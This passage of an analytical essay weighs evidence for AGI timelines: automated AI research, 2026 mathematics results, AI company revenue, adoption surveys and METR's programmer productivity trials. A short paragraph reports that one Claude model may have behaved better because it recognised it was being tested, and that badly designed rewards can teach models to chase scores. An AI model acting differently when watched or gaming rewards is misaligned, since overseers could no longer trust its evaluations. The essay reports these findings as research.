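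By December 2025 Patel had noticed that the companies' spending supported the same conclusion. A supply chain was building environments to teach models to navigate a web browser or make financial models in Excel. People don't rehearse every piece of software they might need before they start work. Patel argued that the training effort is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that AGI isn't close if they won't.

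At a dinner Patel attended, a biologist said that part of her work was deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model for that. Patel thought this missed the point, because another laboratory prepares its slides differently and has its own small tasks, and human workers are valuable because nobody has to build a training programme for each task.

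The purchases are good evidence that today's models don't learn as people do, but much weaker evidence about when that will change. A company that expected continual learning in three years would still buy an Excel environment if it would pay for itself in one. Patel concedes that it makes sense to build in skill with common tools such as browsers once, for all users, but argues that most jobs depend on skills particular to one company. He is probably right about the jobs, but browsers and Excel are common tools, so a company might sensibly buy training in them even for an AI that could learn the rest at work.

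### Research first, other work afterwards

The contrary view is that AI will automate AI research first. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, describes the sequence using terms from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The first step is a "Superhuman AI Researcher", which may be good at little else. It builds better AIs without any involvement from customers, and these quickly lead to a "Top-Expert-Dominating AI" that can do all white-collar work. Mowshowitz puts the chance of the first step in 2027 at under 50%, but not far under.

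Patel had already heard this argument in 2025 and thought it absurd. He objected that the automated researcher was supposed to solve a problem people had struggled with for most of a century, even though it lacked learning abilities that children have. He compared the argument to a shopkeeper's claim that he loses money on every sale but will make it up in volume.

Patel (2026) has since changed his mind. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he writes that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. Now he thinks AIs as good as the best human AI researchers are at most a couple of years away, and possibly a couple of months. He expects AIs at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030. He still says that poor learning holds today's models back in ordinary jobs, but he no longer takes this as evidence that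 they can't automate research.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* explains why that might be so. Ideas on the scale of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, come years apart. In between, researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. Models now do this kind of work well. Even if they never learn to choose good research problems, people could choose the problems and leave nearly everything else to the models. AP (2026) reported that METR, an independent evaluation group, found that Anthropic is developing its systems about twice as fast as a year ago. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that if that acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

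Automated researchers would still need computing power for their experiments. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a model in which software progress is proportional to L^0.55 × C^0.45, where L is research labour, human or AI, and C is computing power for experiments. In this model, ten times the labour gives about 3.5 times the progress (10^0.55) if computing power stays the same, and ten times the progress if computing power also increases tenfold.

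Small experiments may not be enough either, because many improvements to training show their full value only in large runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example of a method that makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient and a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. Davidson guesses that this dependence on scale would slow an intelligence explosion only a little, given how companies probably measure their progress, and he asks them to publish the data that would settle the question.

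On this view, the laboratories need customers mainly for money to buy chips, which investors can also supply. A customer's complaint about a model's bookkeeping would affect research only if the customer cancelled their subscription and the laboratory lost that revenue.

### What has driven progress so far

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote on 4 December 2026 that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on his post. Algorithmic progress means better methods, which get more ability out of the same amount of computing. If better models came mostly from bigger computers instead, automated researchers would have little to contribute until somebody built the computers.

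Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. backslashN (2026) worried in *backslashN's Shortform* that this undermines treaties based on monitoring large computers. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter, replied that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, could still have used more, since the claim covers only "most" of the models.

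Outside estimates agree with Kaplan about the direction. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts many benchmarks on one scale and estimates that better algorithms cut the computing needed to reach a given level about sixfold each year. *My picture of the present in AI* attributes perhaps 60% to 80% of all AI progress to algorithms. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects a burst of breakthroughs in training methods as early as 2027, with AI contributing to them.

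Reed answers, citing the researchers Anson Ho and Beren Millidge, that most of the gain in intelligence per unit of computing seems to come from better data, not better algorithms. The two are hard to separate in an efficiency estimate because both let a company reach a given score with less computing. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments. If much of the progress comes from those, someone who knows the work has to write the tasks and decide what counts as a good answer.

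That person doesn't have to be a customer, though. A company can hire doctors and lawyers to write tasks without selling anything to a hospital or a law firm. Reed accepts that a laboratory could build its own factories and have the workers wear cameras, but he expects this to be slow and very expensive. His premise that skill requires practice is much more convincing than his conclusion that the practice has to come from deployment.

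Kaplan's (2026) post, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, also contains data on what practice adds. The post responds to Pachocki's proposal that laboratories limit their own pace partly by pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. Reinforcement learning (RL) comes afterwards and doesn't change this loss. The table lists OpenAI's published losses beside scores on Anthropic's version of a capability index that combines many benchmarks, as 机器之心 reports them.

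| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability index (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 predict text about equally well, but o3 scores 22 points higher, and much of that gain came from reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than any of the others but scores lower than o1. Practice evidently matters a great deal, as Reed says, but OpenAI could give its models this practice before releasing them.

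Loss alone is also a poor target for automated researchers. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's loss has been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. But OpenAI measures this loss on text from its own codebase. A company that automated the search for lower loss on this text would get models that are very good at predicting OpenAI's code, and it would need other tests to find out whether they had improved at anything else.

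### The mathematics of 2026

The best test so far of whether AI can advance without feedback from use comes from mathematics and theoretical computer science. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*, nine outside mathematicians verified the proof.

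In October OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that 3-SAT, a basic logic problem, takes exponentially long to solve. Lance Fortnow writes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the refutation came with a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and that researchers found simpler proofs within days. Anthropic also had a refutation, and reported in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm with no human input.

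In November OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the minimum number of operations needed to multiply two very large n-by-n matrices is about n^2.25. Many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2, as Andreas Maier explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026). On 4 December another internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by constructing spaces that can be matched to the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) notes that Lean has checked the main result.

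Unreleased models did this work, with little input from anyone's experience with a product. Someone who had spent 2026 seeing a chatbot make mistakes on invoices would have had no reason to expect these results. So the general claim that frontier capabilities can't advance without applied feedback is false. Patel's disbelief in 2025 also looks misplaced, because models that he says still lack basic learning abilities have now solved problems that people had worked on for decades.

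The results in mathematics do not refute Reed's narrower claim. A written proof, like code, is the finished work, and a model can practise with a proof checker without needing customers. Although his essay concentrates on code, his reasoning also implies rapid progress in mathematics. Someone who expects research to be automated first would have expected the same progress. The results are therefore weak evidence about whether medicine or management will follow without deployment, with a likelihood ratio not far from 1.

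AI's advances reach a little beyond what a machine can check. On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, and about 45% of them came with computer-checkable proof code, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). People had to read the arguments in the rest. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts over a sign error the day after posting them.

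The model's failure rate would matter more in other fields than in mathematics. Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and that it solved or made progress on 372, roughly 9%. That is a great success in mathematics, where a failed attempt uses only some computing time and can be discarded, but a doctor can't try ten treatments that fail for each one that works.

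AI research is closer to mathematics than to medicine here because a laboratory can score many experiments automatically, but it is still subject to Goodhart's law. Anthropic gave Claude agents an open problem about whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one, with a score fixed in advance. The agents did far better on that score than two human researchers, but their result didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells.

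### From proofs to medicine, law and management

There is little evidence on whether training on checkable tasks improves other work. Scores rose on a broad range of benchmarks from GPT-4o to o3, but benchmarks tend to have definite answers. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found no acceleration on a test that recent RL had not focused on. This fits Reed's view that models improve where they practise, but it is only one test, and models could have kept improving on it at the old rate. Astra's success in the ARC Prize Foundation's unfamiliar games is evidence against Reed's view, but only for small, closed games.

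Anthropic has tentative evidence that stronger models are better at transferring what they learn in training. It compared four Claude models that went through the later stages of training together and scored each for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better. The smallest, Haiku 5.5, scored 3.19 and the largest, Fable 5.2, scored 2.67, with the other two between them in order of size. According to 机器之心, Kaplan calls this preliminary because Fable also showed the most awareness of being tested, and may have behaved better for that reason. He also warns that a single badly designed reward among thousands of environments can teach a model to chase scores. A convincing way to test transfer would be to train two copies of one model, give only one of them extra mathematics, and have lawyers or doctors compare their work blind.

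Law is probably the easiest of the three fields for an AI company to make progress in without outside users. Legal work is mostly text, the archives are enormous, and Reed himself lists some of it, along with code, as work Anthropic can practise as its own customer. But a court judgment takes months and doesn't show what would have happened if the lawyer had argued differently.

In medicine, a model can practise diagnosis on old records that include what happened to the patient. But to find out whether a new treatment works, somebody has to give it to people and wait. No learning method removes that wait, although a better one might need fewer trials.

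Reed's argument fits management best. Most of what managers do leaves no usable record, and the results depend on other people who are making their own plans. Narayanan expects AI to take over the tasks that people understand well enough to specify, and to leave people the work between those tasks, which is essential but hard to formalise. If he is right, a laboratory would struggle even to specify what to train its model to do.

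The research-first view requires automated researchers to find a learning method good enough for an AI to learn management the way a new manager does, even if none of this transfers directly. Nobody can yet test whether they will, and informed people give very different probabilities. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo gave a probability above 50% that an intelligence explosion will produce AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029. Ege Erdil, whose median date for full automation is 2040, still gave it about 20%.

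### What developers learn from use

Developers learn from use, but much of what Anthropic reports learning comes from its own staff. It tracks how often they correct Claude or take over from it mid-task. For one study, it collected 129 moments from early 2026 when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn. It showed various models the session up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. It preferred the model's idea 51% of the time for Anthropic's best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for its best of April 2026.

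Anthropic chose moments when the researcher was known to have gone wrong, so these figures don't show that Claude has better judgement than the company's researchers. But the sessions are very good applied feedback, because they record the work, the mistake and the outcome. They also concern the work that a laboratory has to automate if it wants AI to build AI, and Anthropic can collect them without customers.

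Customers' conversations cover far more kinds of work, but they often don't include the outcome. Few people who ask ChatGPT about their health are likely to come back and report whether the advice was right. A developer who trained on their immediate reactions would reward answers that please users.

Continual learning would change this, because the AI would still be there when the results came in. Patel suggested in 2025 that even without automated research, copies of such an AI could work throughout the economy and pool what they learned, until one system knew how to do every job. He called this a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion". He expected each additional copy to add less, since the first thousand AI consultants would learn a great deal but the millionth might see nothing new.

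Customers would be among the first to notice an explosion of this kind. Patel expected companies to release a broken early version of continual learning long before a version that worked as well as human learning, so people should have time to see the explosion coming. His test was whether an AI video editor could, after six months, understand his preferences and audience as well as a human editor would. In June 2025 he gave even odds that he could hire such an editor by 2032.

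## Revenue, profits and adoption figures

Patel's test for an AI video editor was whether he could hire one. Firms make a similar decision whenever they pay an AI company's bill, so revenue combines a great many judgements about whether the models are worth having. Unlike survey answers, these judgements cost the customer money. But what customers pay also depends on many things other than the models' abilities.

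### What Anthropic and OpenAI earn

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic applied to list its shares on Nasdaq. The company is legally liable if its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), misleads investors, but the accounts in it stopped at the end of June. The only third-quarter figure was a preliminary one, reported in mid-October in *Ahead of IPO, Anthropic reveals its revenue grew 45% sequentially to $16.8B* (Wheatley, 2026). It put revenue at $16.8 billion, up 45% on the second quarter. Anthropic filed an amended prospectus on 2 November. It showed third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion, up 47% on the previous quarter and more than tenfold on a year earlier, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Revenue had grown 144% in the second quarter.

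OpenAI has put off its own listing until 2027, so its figures come from leaks. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) relies on an unnamed person who knew what the company had told investors on 10 November. OpenAI declined to comment. 凤凰网's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026) adds that more than 100 million people pay for its products and that sales to businesses doubled in the quarter and made up about half of the total.

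| Third quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17.0 billion | about $10 billion |
| Growth on the second quarter | 47% | nearly 50% |
| Operating loss | $0.6 billion | $10.9 billion |
| Adjusted operating margin | 15% | −109% |
| Where the figures come from | Unaudited accounts in a prospectus | Press reports citing unnamed people |

The revenue row exaggerates the gap between the two companies. Both sell some of their models through cloud providers such as Microsoft, but they record these sales differently, and accounting rules allow both methods. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* explains that when a customer spends $1 this way, Anthropic counts the whole dollar as revenue and lists the provider's share as a cost, while OpenAI counts only its own cut of roughly 20 cents.

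The losses are even harder to interpret. Anthropic blamed its operating loss on $5.0 billion of computing rented at short notice and $2.0 billion in charges for matching its employees' donations to charity. Without the donation charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Its net loss for the first nine months was $104 billion, but AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) notes that $94 billion of this was an accounting charge. Anthropic had raised money with notes that convert into shares, and the charge grows when investors value the company more highly, because the notes become more valuable.

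OpenAI spends about two dollars for every dollar it earns. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) cites the Wall Street Journal's judgement that the company "remains far off from profitability". These losses are serious for investors but reveal little about the models, because an AI company can lose money on a product that customers like if it spends enough on developing the next one.

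### The comparison with wages

At last quarter's rate, Anthropic would take in about $68 billion a year and OpenAI about $40 billion. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, and Patel argues from this gap that today's AI isn't AGI.

Anthropic uses the same gap to show how much room it has to grow. In August the Wall Street Journal reported that the company was preparing to tell investors that its "total addressable market", the revenue it would have if it made every possible sale, was more than $30 trillion a year. The estimate reportedly covers all the work that AI models could do (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's $30 trillion market size estimate*). Fred Hickey, an investment newsletter writer, called it absurd because the American economy produces only $32.5 trillion a year, but Anthropic sells worldwide, and the world economy is nearly four times that size. The estimate's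 main weakness is that it values the work at what people charge for it.

Suppose an AI can do a job that pays $100,000 a year, and running it costs $4,000. A company with no competitors might charge $80,000. If five companies sold equally good AIs, they would undercut one another until the price was close to the cost, say $5,000. The AI does the same work in both cases, but it brings in sixteen times as much revenue in the first.

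At the competitive price, 5% of the wage, an AI that did all $30 trillion worth of work would bring in $1.5 trillion a year, about fourteen times the current combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI. At 1% of the wage, it would bring in $300 billion, less than three times their current revenue. So Patel's argument still holds if the AI's work is sold at a steep discount, but not at an extreme one. Present revenue is good evidence that AI isn't already doing most knowledge work, though observing any office would show that too. It is much weaker evidence on whether an AI able to do the work exists, because the seller might have few copies to sell or have only just begun selling them.

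### What happens if the growth continues

Anthropic's revenue rose from under $6 billion a year to $68 billion a year in twelve months, and growth that fast can distract from the level of revenue. The table starts from the third quarter and shows when four times the quarter's revenue would pass $1 trillion.

| Assumed growth | Quarters until $1 trillion a year | Approximate date |
|---|---|---|
| 144% a quarter, as in the second quarter of 2026 | about 3 | mid-2027 |
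| 47% a quarter, as in the third | about 7 | mid-2028 |
| Half of that, about 23% a quarter | about 13 | end of 2029 |
| Growth shrinks by two thirds every quarter, as it did from the second to the third | never | levels off near $84 billion a year |

All four rows come from the same accounts. *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) ran into this problem in estimating revenue for next year alone. It got about $82 billion by assuming the slowdown would continue, and $193 billion by using the slowest of the eight growth rates it had measured.

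Anthropic doesn't seem to expect the outcome in the second row either. It told investors it expects its growth rate to decline, and it reportedly aims for close to $200 billion a year in revenue by the end of the decade.

Even a correct extrapolation of revenue would predict when sales will reach a certain level, not when AGI will arrive. If Anthropic doubled its computing capacity and sold all of it at today's prices, its revenue would double without any change in the model. A trillion dollars in sales would show that customers had found an enormous amount of use for AI, but the models might have been able to do that work years earlier, or they might be doing one kind of work extremely well and the rest badly.

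### Why revenue and ability come apart

Companies can lose revenue by cutting prices when they release better models. Between the second and third quarters, Anthropic lost about $600 million in revenue to contractual discounts and to price cuts introduced with new versions of its models. Without them, its revenue would have grown by about 52% instead of 47%. Over the same months, OpenAI won customers with better models and what The Straits Times calls "aggressive price cuts".

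In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) gives several reasons for Anthropic's slower growth: customers disliked three Opus models in a row, Fable had problems with data retention, and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. If he is right about Astra, Anthropic's growth slowed partly because a rival's AI had improved. A company's revenue depends on how far it is ahead of its rivals, so it can be a misleading guide to progress in the field as a whole. The combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI is a better guide. It grew by about 48% in the quarter, though the companies' different accounting methods make this figure rough.

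Repeat purchases are better evidence that the models do useful work. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about 80% of the company's revenue in the first half of the year came from businesses that pay by usage. Much of its revenue comes under contracts that let customers cut back or leave with little or no notice. Yet *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) puts its net revenue retention at about 900%, which means that existing customers spent about nine times as much as they had a year before. It would be hard to explain by hype alone why customers who had used the product for a year and could have left spent so much more on it.

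But these purchases don't show how much the customers gained. If one firm pays $1 million for work that would otherwise have cost it $10 million, and another pays $1 million for an experiment that fails, Anthropic earns the same revenue from both. Most of the first firm's benefit stays with the firm, or goes to its customers if competition forces it to lower its prices. Usage fees also cover unsuccessful attempts, so a customer pays for the computing an AI agent uses overnight even if the program it writes never runs.

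Sales also depend on how many chips a company has. Anthropic paid much more than its usual price for that $5.0 billion of short-term computing, which suggests that demand had exceeded its supply. It must also divide its chips between customers and research. In the first half of 2026 it spent $2.4 billion on serving its models to customers and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for developing new ones. A company that believed automated research was close might sensibly move even more chips from customers to research, which would hurt its revenue while its research sped up.

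Anthropic expects to need far more capacity and has committed to spending about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure, with $70 billion due within a year. As of June, the customer contracts it had signed but not yet fulfilled were worth only about $10.8 billion. The spending commitments are evidence of how much demand the company expects, but they don't show that the demand will appear.

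Much of the revenue comes from programming. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* called Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, the "biggest catalyst" of the company's growth. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) credits the tool with 54% of the market for coding AI in large firms and counts this as a risk, because revenue would suffer if that market stopped growing. Programming is also the field where Reed would expect models to be best, since they have so much finished work to train on. An AI company could therefore become very large by automating software development, and its accounts would not show whether its models could run a warehouse or argue a case in court.

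Anthropic's customers are more varied than this suggests. More than 11,900 had spent at least $100,000 in the previous twelve months, and about 250 had spent over $10 million. Sacra, which researches private companies, puts the five largest customers' share of revenue at about a quarter for the first nine months of 2026 and 21% for the third quarter. Anthropic is becoming less dependent on a few buyers, although most of its customers may still be buying help with code.

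Companies earn nothing directly from models they keep to themselves. The OpenAI model behind October's 722 mathematics manuscripts had no customers, so its ability could not be judged from sales.

### When a contract measured AGI in dollars

OpenAI and Microsoft, its most important early backer, once agreed to use financial returns as part of a test for AGI. They needed a test because Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology did not extend to AGI. According to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, which summarises reporting by The Information, the agreement required systems that could outperform humans at most commercially valuable work and that had generated the maximum returns due to OpenAI's early investors, around $100 billion. The first condition is close to the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter.

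In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI released Astra and Brockman announced the "AGI era", but the company made an operating loss of $10.9 billion and its profits moved further from the threshold. A company with a dominant product and modest technology could also have met the threshold without building AGI. Alphabet, Google's parent company, made about $100 billion in profit in 2024, mostly from advertising, and nobody took that as a sign of AGI. An AGI that OpenAI gave away, or had to sell at cost because its rivals had one too, would not have met the threshold.

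The profit test would have measured OpenAI's ability to charge more than its costs. It still made some sense as a contract term, because accountants can check a profit and Microsoft had good reason to want a condition that OpenAI couldn't meet just by making an announcement.

In October 2025, the companies announced in *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership* that an independent panel of experts would now have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. They also extended Microsoft's rights to 2032 and expanded them to cover models developed after AGI, which made a declaration much less threatening to Microsoft. A panel could at least have looked at what a model did instead of what it earned, but it would have faced the disagreements about definitions that Astra later provoked.

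On 27 February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft stated that their contract's definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it had been achieved were unchanged. Two months later, OpenAI announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage but with a cap on the total. Willison (2026), a programmer who had followed the contract's AGI clause as it changed, took this to mean that the clause was dead. Quartz (2026) concluded that Microsoft no longer has to assess whether OpenAI has reached AGI before working out what the two companies owe each other.

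At the start of 2026, a formal declaration of AGI would have sent OpenAI before a panel and could have changed what it owed Microsoft. By September, calling a model AGI no longer had these consequences, which is a reason to give Brockman's statement that month less weight as evidence.

### Who uses AI at work

Adoption surveys avoid the problem of prices, because a firm that spends very little on AI counts as much as one that spends a great deal. But their results depend heavily on who is surveyed and what counts as use.

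The US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey asks a sample of about 1.2 million firms, in rotating groups, whether they used AI in the past two weeks. Until late 2025 the question was about using AI "in producing goods or services", so a plumber who used ChatGPT to write invoices could truthfully have answered no. When the Bureau began asking about AI in any business function instead, the share of firms answering yes jumped from about 10% to about 17%, although the firms had hardly changed. A chart that joins the figures from before and after the new wording therefore makes adoption look faster than it was. The share has since risen to a quarter, and it is above 60% among computing and publishing firms, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026).

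Gallup surveys employees and gets a much higher number. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) reports that 53% of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily. The 53% includes people who asked a chatbot for help with just three emails in a year, so the daily figure is a better guide to whether AI has become part of people's jobs.

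The Census and Gallup figures can both be right. If a town has nine five-person shops where nobody uses AI and one company where all 500 employees do, 10% of its businesses use AI but 92% of its workers do. Employees may also use a chatbot without telling the manager who fills in the Census form.

Neither survey measures whether the AI did the work well. McKinsey, the consulting firm, comes closer to measuring this by asking businesspeople whether AI has affected their company's operating profit. In *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, the share that reported any effect was unchanged at 37%, although models had improved a great deal and Anthropic's revenue had multiplied since the previous survey.

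Several explanations could reconcile these facts. The 37% measures only how many companies benefit, so it would stay flat if those companies were now benefiting much more. Anthropic's retention figure fits this explanation, since it shows existing customers buying far more. Spending may also have grown faster than results, which would be bad for the AI companies if it continued. A firm's profit may not change even when AI makes its staff much faster, because its competitors have the same tools and they all end up charging less. McKinsey's respondents also have to estimate what profits would have been without AI, which very few companies can know. The flat figure is a good reason to doubt that AI has already transformed most businesses, but it is a poor measure of what the models can do.

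### The claim that 95% of pilots fail

The most famous of these adoption figures comes from *The GenAI Divide* by Challapally, Pease and colleagues. NANDA, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) project that develops infrastructure for AI agents, published it in July 2025. *The GenAI Divide* reported that businesses had invested $30 billion to $40 billion in generative AI and that 95% of organisations were getting no return. Newspapers and investors generally repeated the 95% figure as "95% of AI pilots fail".

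The researchers reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects, interviewed people from 52 organisations, and collected 153 survey responses from senior leaders at four industry conferences. None of these is a random sample of companies. The 95% comes from a chart of organisations' progress with AI tools built for a specific task. It shows that 60% had evaluated such a tool, 20% had piloted one, and 5% had put one into use with a marked effect on productivity or profit.

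The failure rate for pilots should exclude organisations that never ran one. In the chart, 20% of organisations ran a pilot and 5% succeeded, so the failure rate was 75%. The report's summary encouraged the confusion by describing the 5% as a share of pilots, while the chart treats it as a share of organisations. If the percentages come from the 52 organisations in the interviews, only about ten had run a pilot and two or three had succeeded, so one more success would have changed the result noticeably.

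A second set of figures in the same chart got much less attention. For general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, 50% of organisations had run a pilot and 40% had gone on to successful use, so 80% of those that ran a pilot succeeded. The researchers also found that employees at over 90% of the companies regularly used personal AI tools for work, though only about 40% of the companies had bought a subscription. Someone who read only the headline would not have known that workers liked the technology enough to use it without being asked.

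The study also defined success strictly. An interviewee had to report a marked and lasting effect, and the researchers looked for returns about six months after the pilot. A tool that saved a little time, or took a year to produce returns, counted as a failure. The researchers warned that the figures were only directionally accurate and that organisations might define success differently.

NANDA's report attributes the failures to tools that did not remember feedback or adapt to the way a company worked. It also finds that tools bought from outside suppliers reached deployment about twice as often as tools that companies built themselves. The complaint about memory and adaptation is the same one Patel made about his transcripts, from a different group of customers, and it points more to an ability the tools lack than to slow-moving managers. But NANDA works on the kind of connected agents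 that the report recommends as the remedy, so it had an interest in this diagnosis.

The study also covered the AI of early 2025. The interviews finished before OpenAI released GPT-5 and more than a year before Astra, so they are almost no evidence for or against Brockman's claim.

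## Experiments and field studies of people working with AI

The NANDA researchers asked managers whether AI had helped, and the answers depend on what the managers noticed and remembered. An experiment can instead time the same kind of work with and without AI. Much of the best evidence comes from programming, because programmers adopted AI early and their work leaves detailed records.

### METR's trial of early 2025

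The best-known experiment found that AI made people slower. METR, an independent evaluation group, ran it between February and June 2025 with 16 programmers who contribute to large open-source projects (software whose code anyone can read and improve). *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports that the participants had worked on their projects for an average of five years and that the projects averaged over a million lines of code.

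Each programmer listed real tasks they needed to do, such as fixing a bug, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined, for each of the 246 tasks, whether the programmer could use AI. Most programmers used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, then among the best models. Because the programmers defined the tasks before the coin flip, producing longer code or splitting one task into several could not by itself make AI look useful.

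The trial measured the change in average time:

S = (time with AI allowed ÷ time without AI) − 1

Tasks took 19% longer when the programmers could use AI (S = +19%). The confidence interval ran from 2% to 39%, so the size of the slowdown is very uncertain. Before the trial, the programmers expected AI to cut their times by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut them by 20%. Outside experts' forecasts were even further off, with economists predicting a cut of 39% and machine-learning researchers a cut of 38%.

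The programmers predicted fairly well which tasks would take longest, with a correlation of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times, but they misjudged the effect of AI.

Screen recordings suggest that, with AI, the programmers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, checking the AI's output and doing nothing visible. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to its code. They also knew their projects extremely well, including many unwritten conventions that the AI didn't follow.

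The programmers could choose whether to use AI on the tasks that allowed it. A programmer who knew when AI would waste time could have worked without it in those cases and lost almost no time, so the programmers' optimism was probably one cause of the slowdown. Becker and colleagues also warned that AI might speed people up a lot on new projects or unfamiliar code, and that later models might speed up the same programmers on the same projects.

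### Programmers who refused to work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, including agents that can work on a task for some time without supervision. It had 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, February 2026) reported the results.

| Group | Programmers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
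|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning participants | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new participants | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both intervals from the second trial include zero, so these data alone don't establish that AI saved any time. METR was more worried that a growing share of programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% told METR they held back some tasks for the same reason. One said, "I avoid issues like AI can finish things in just 2 hours", referring to work that would take 20 hours by hand.

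Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI. AI makes no difference to six of them and cuts the other four to half an hour each, which reduces the total from 20 hours to 14, a saving of 30%. If the programmer withholds those four tasks from a trial because doing them by hand would be miserable, the trial will show no time saved.

METR (2026) listed other problems. It had cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably drove some people away. One participant finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Others worked on something else while an agent was running and then found it hard to report how long either job had taken. METR concluded that AI was probably speeding programmers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but that its data were "only very weak evidence" of how much.

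*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an outside reanalysis by a blogger, gives a rough idea of how much the missing tasks could change the result. It found a speed-up of 6% across the whole sample and 12% on tasks where the programmer had expected AI to save at least an hour. The programmer who gained most was about 25% faster. If half the tasks and programmers were missing, and those resembled the most favourable ones in the data, the overall speed-up would be about 20%. TFD chose assumptions that favour AI, but nobody can check them, and AI might have sped up the missing tasks more than any in the sample.

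The refusals are themselves evidence that programmers strongly prefer working with AI, since people gave up paid work to avoid programming by hand. But this preference doesn't show that they work faster with it. Participants in the first trial also believed that AI helped them, and some found the work less tiring even though it took longer.

METR has since tried a design in which every participant uses AI. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (published 30 November 2026), participants all tried to speed up the same program, which gives a model further training. Each had eight hours of active work and a randomly assigned Claude model, either Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as people with Opus 4.6 got in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times. This was a pilot on a single task with a clear numerical goal, and such tasks suit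 AI well. It also compares two models, so it doesn't measure how much either one adds to a person working alone.

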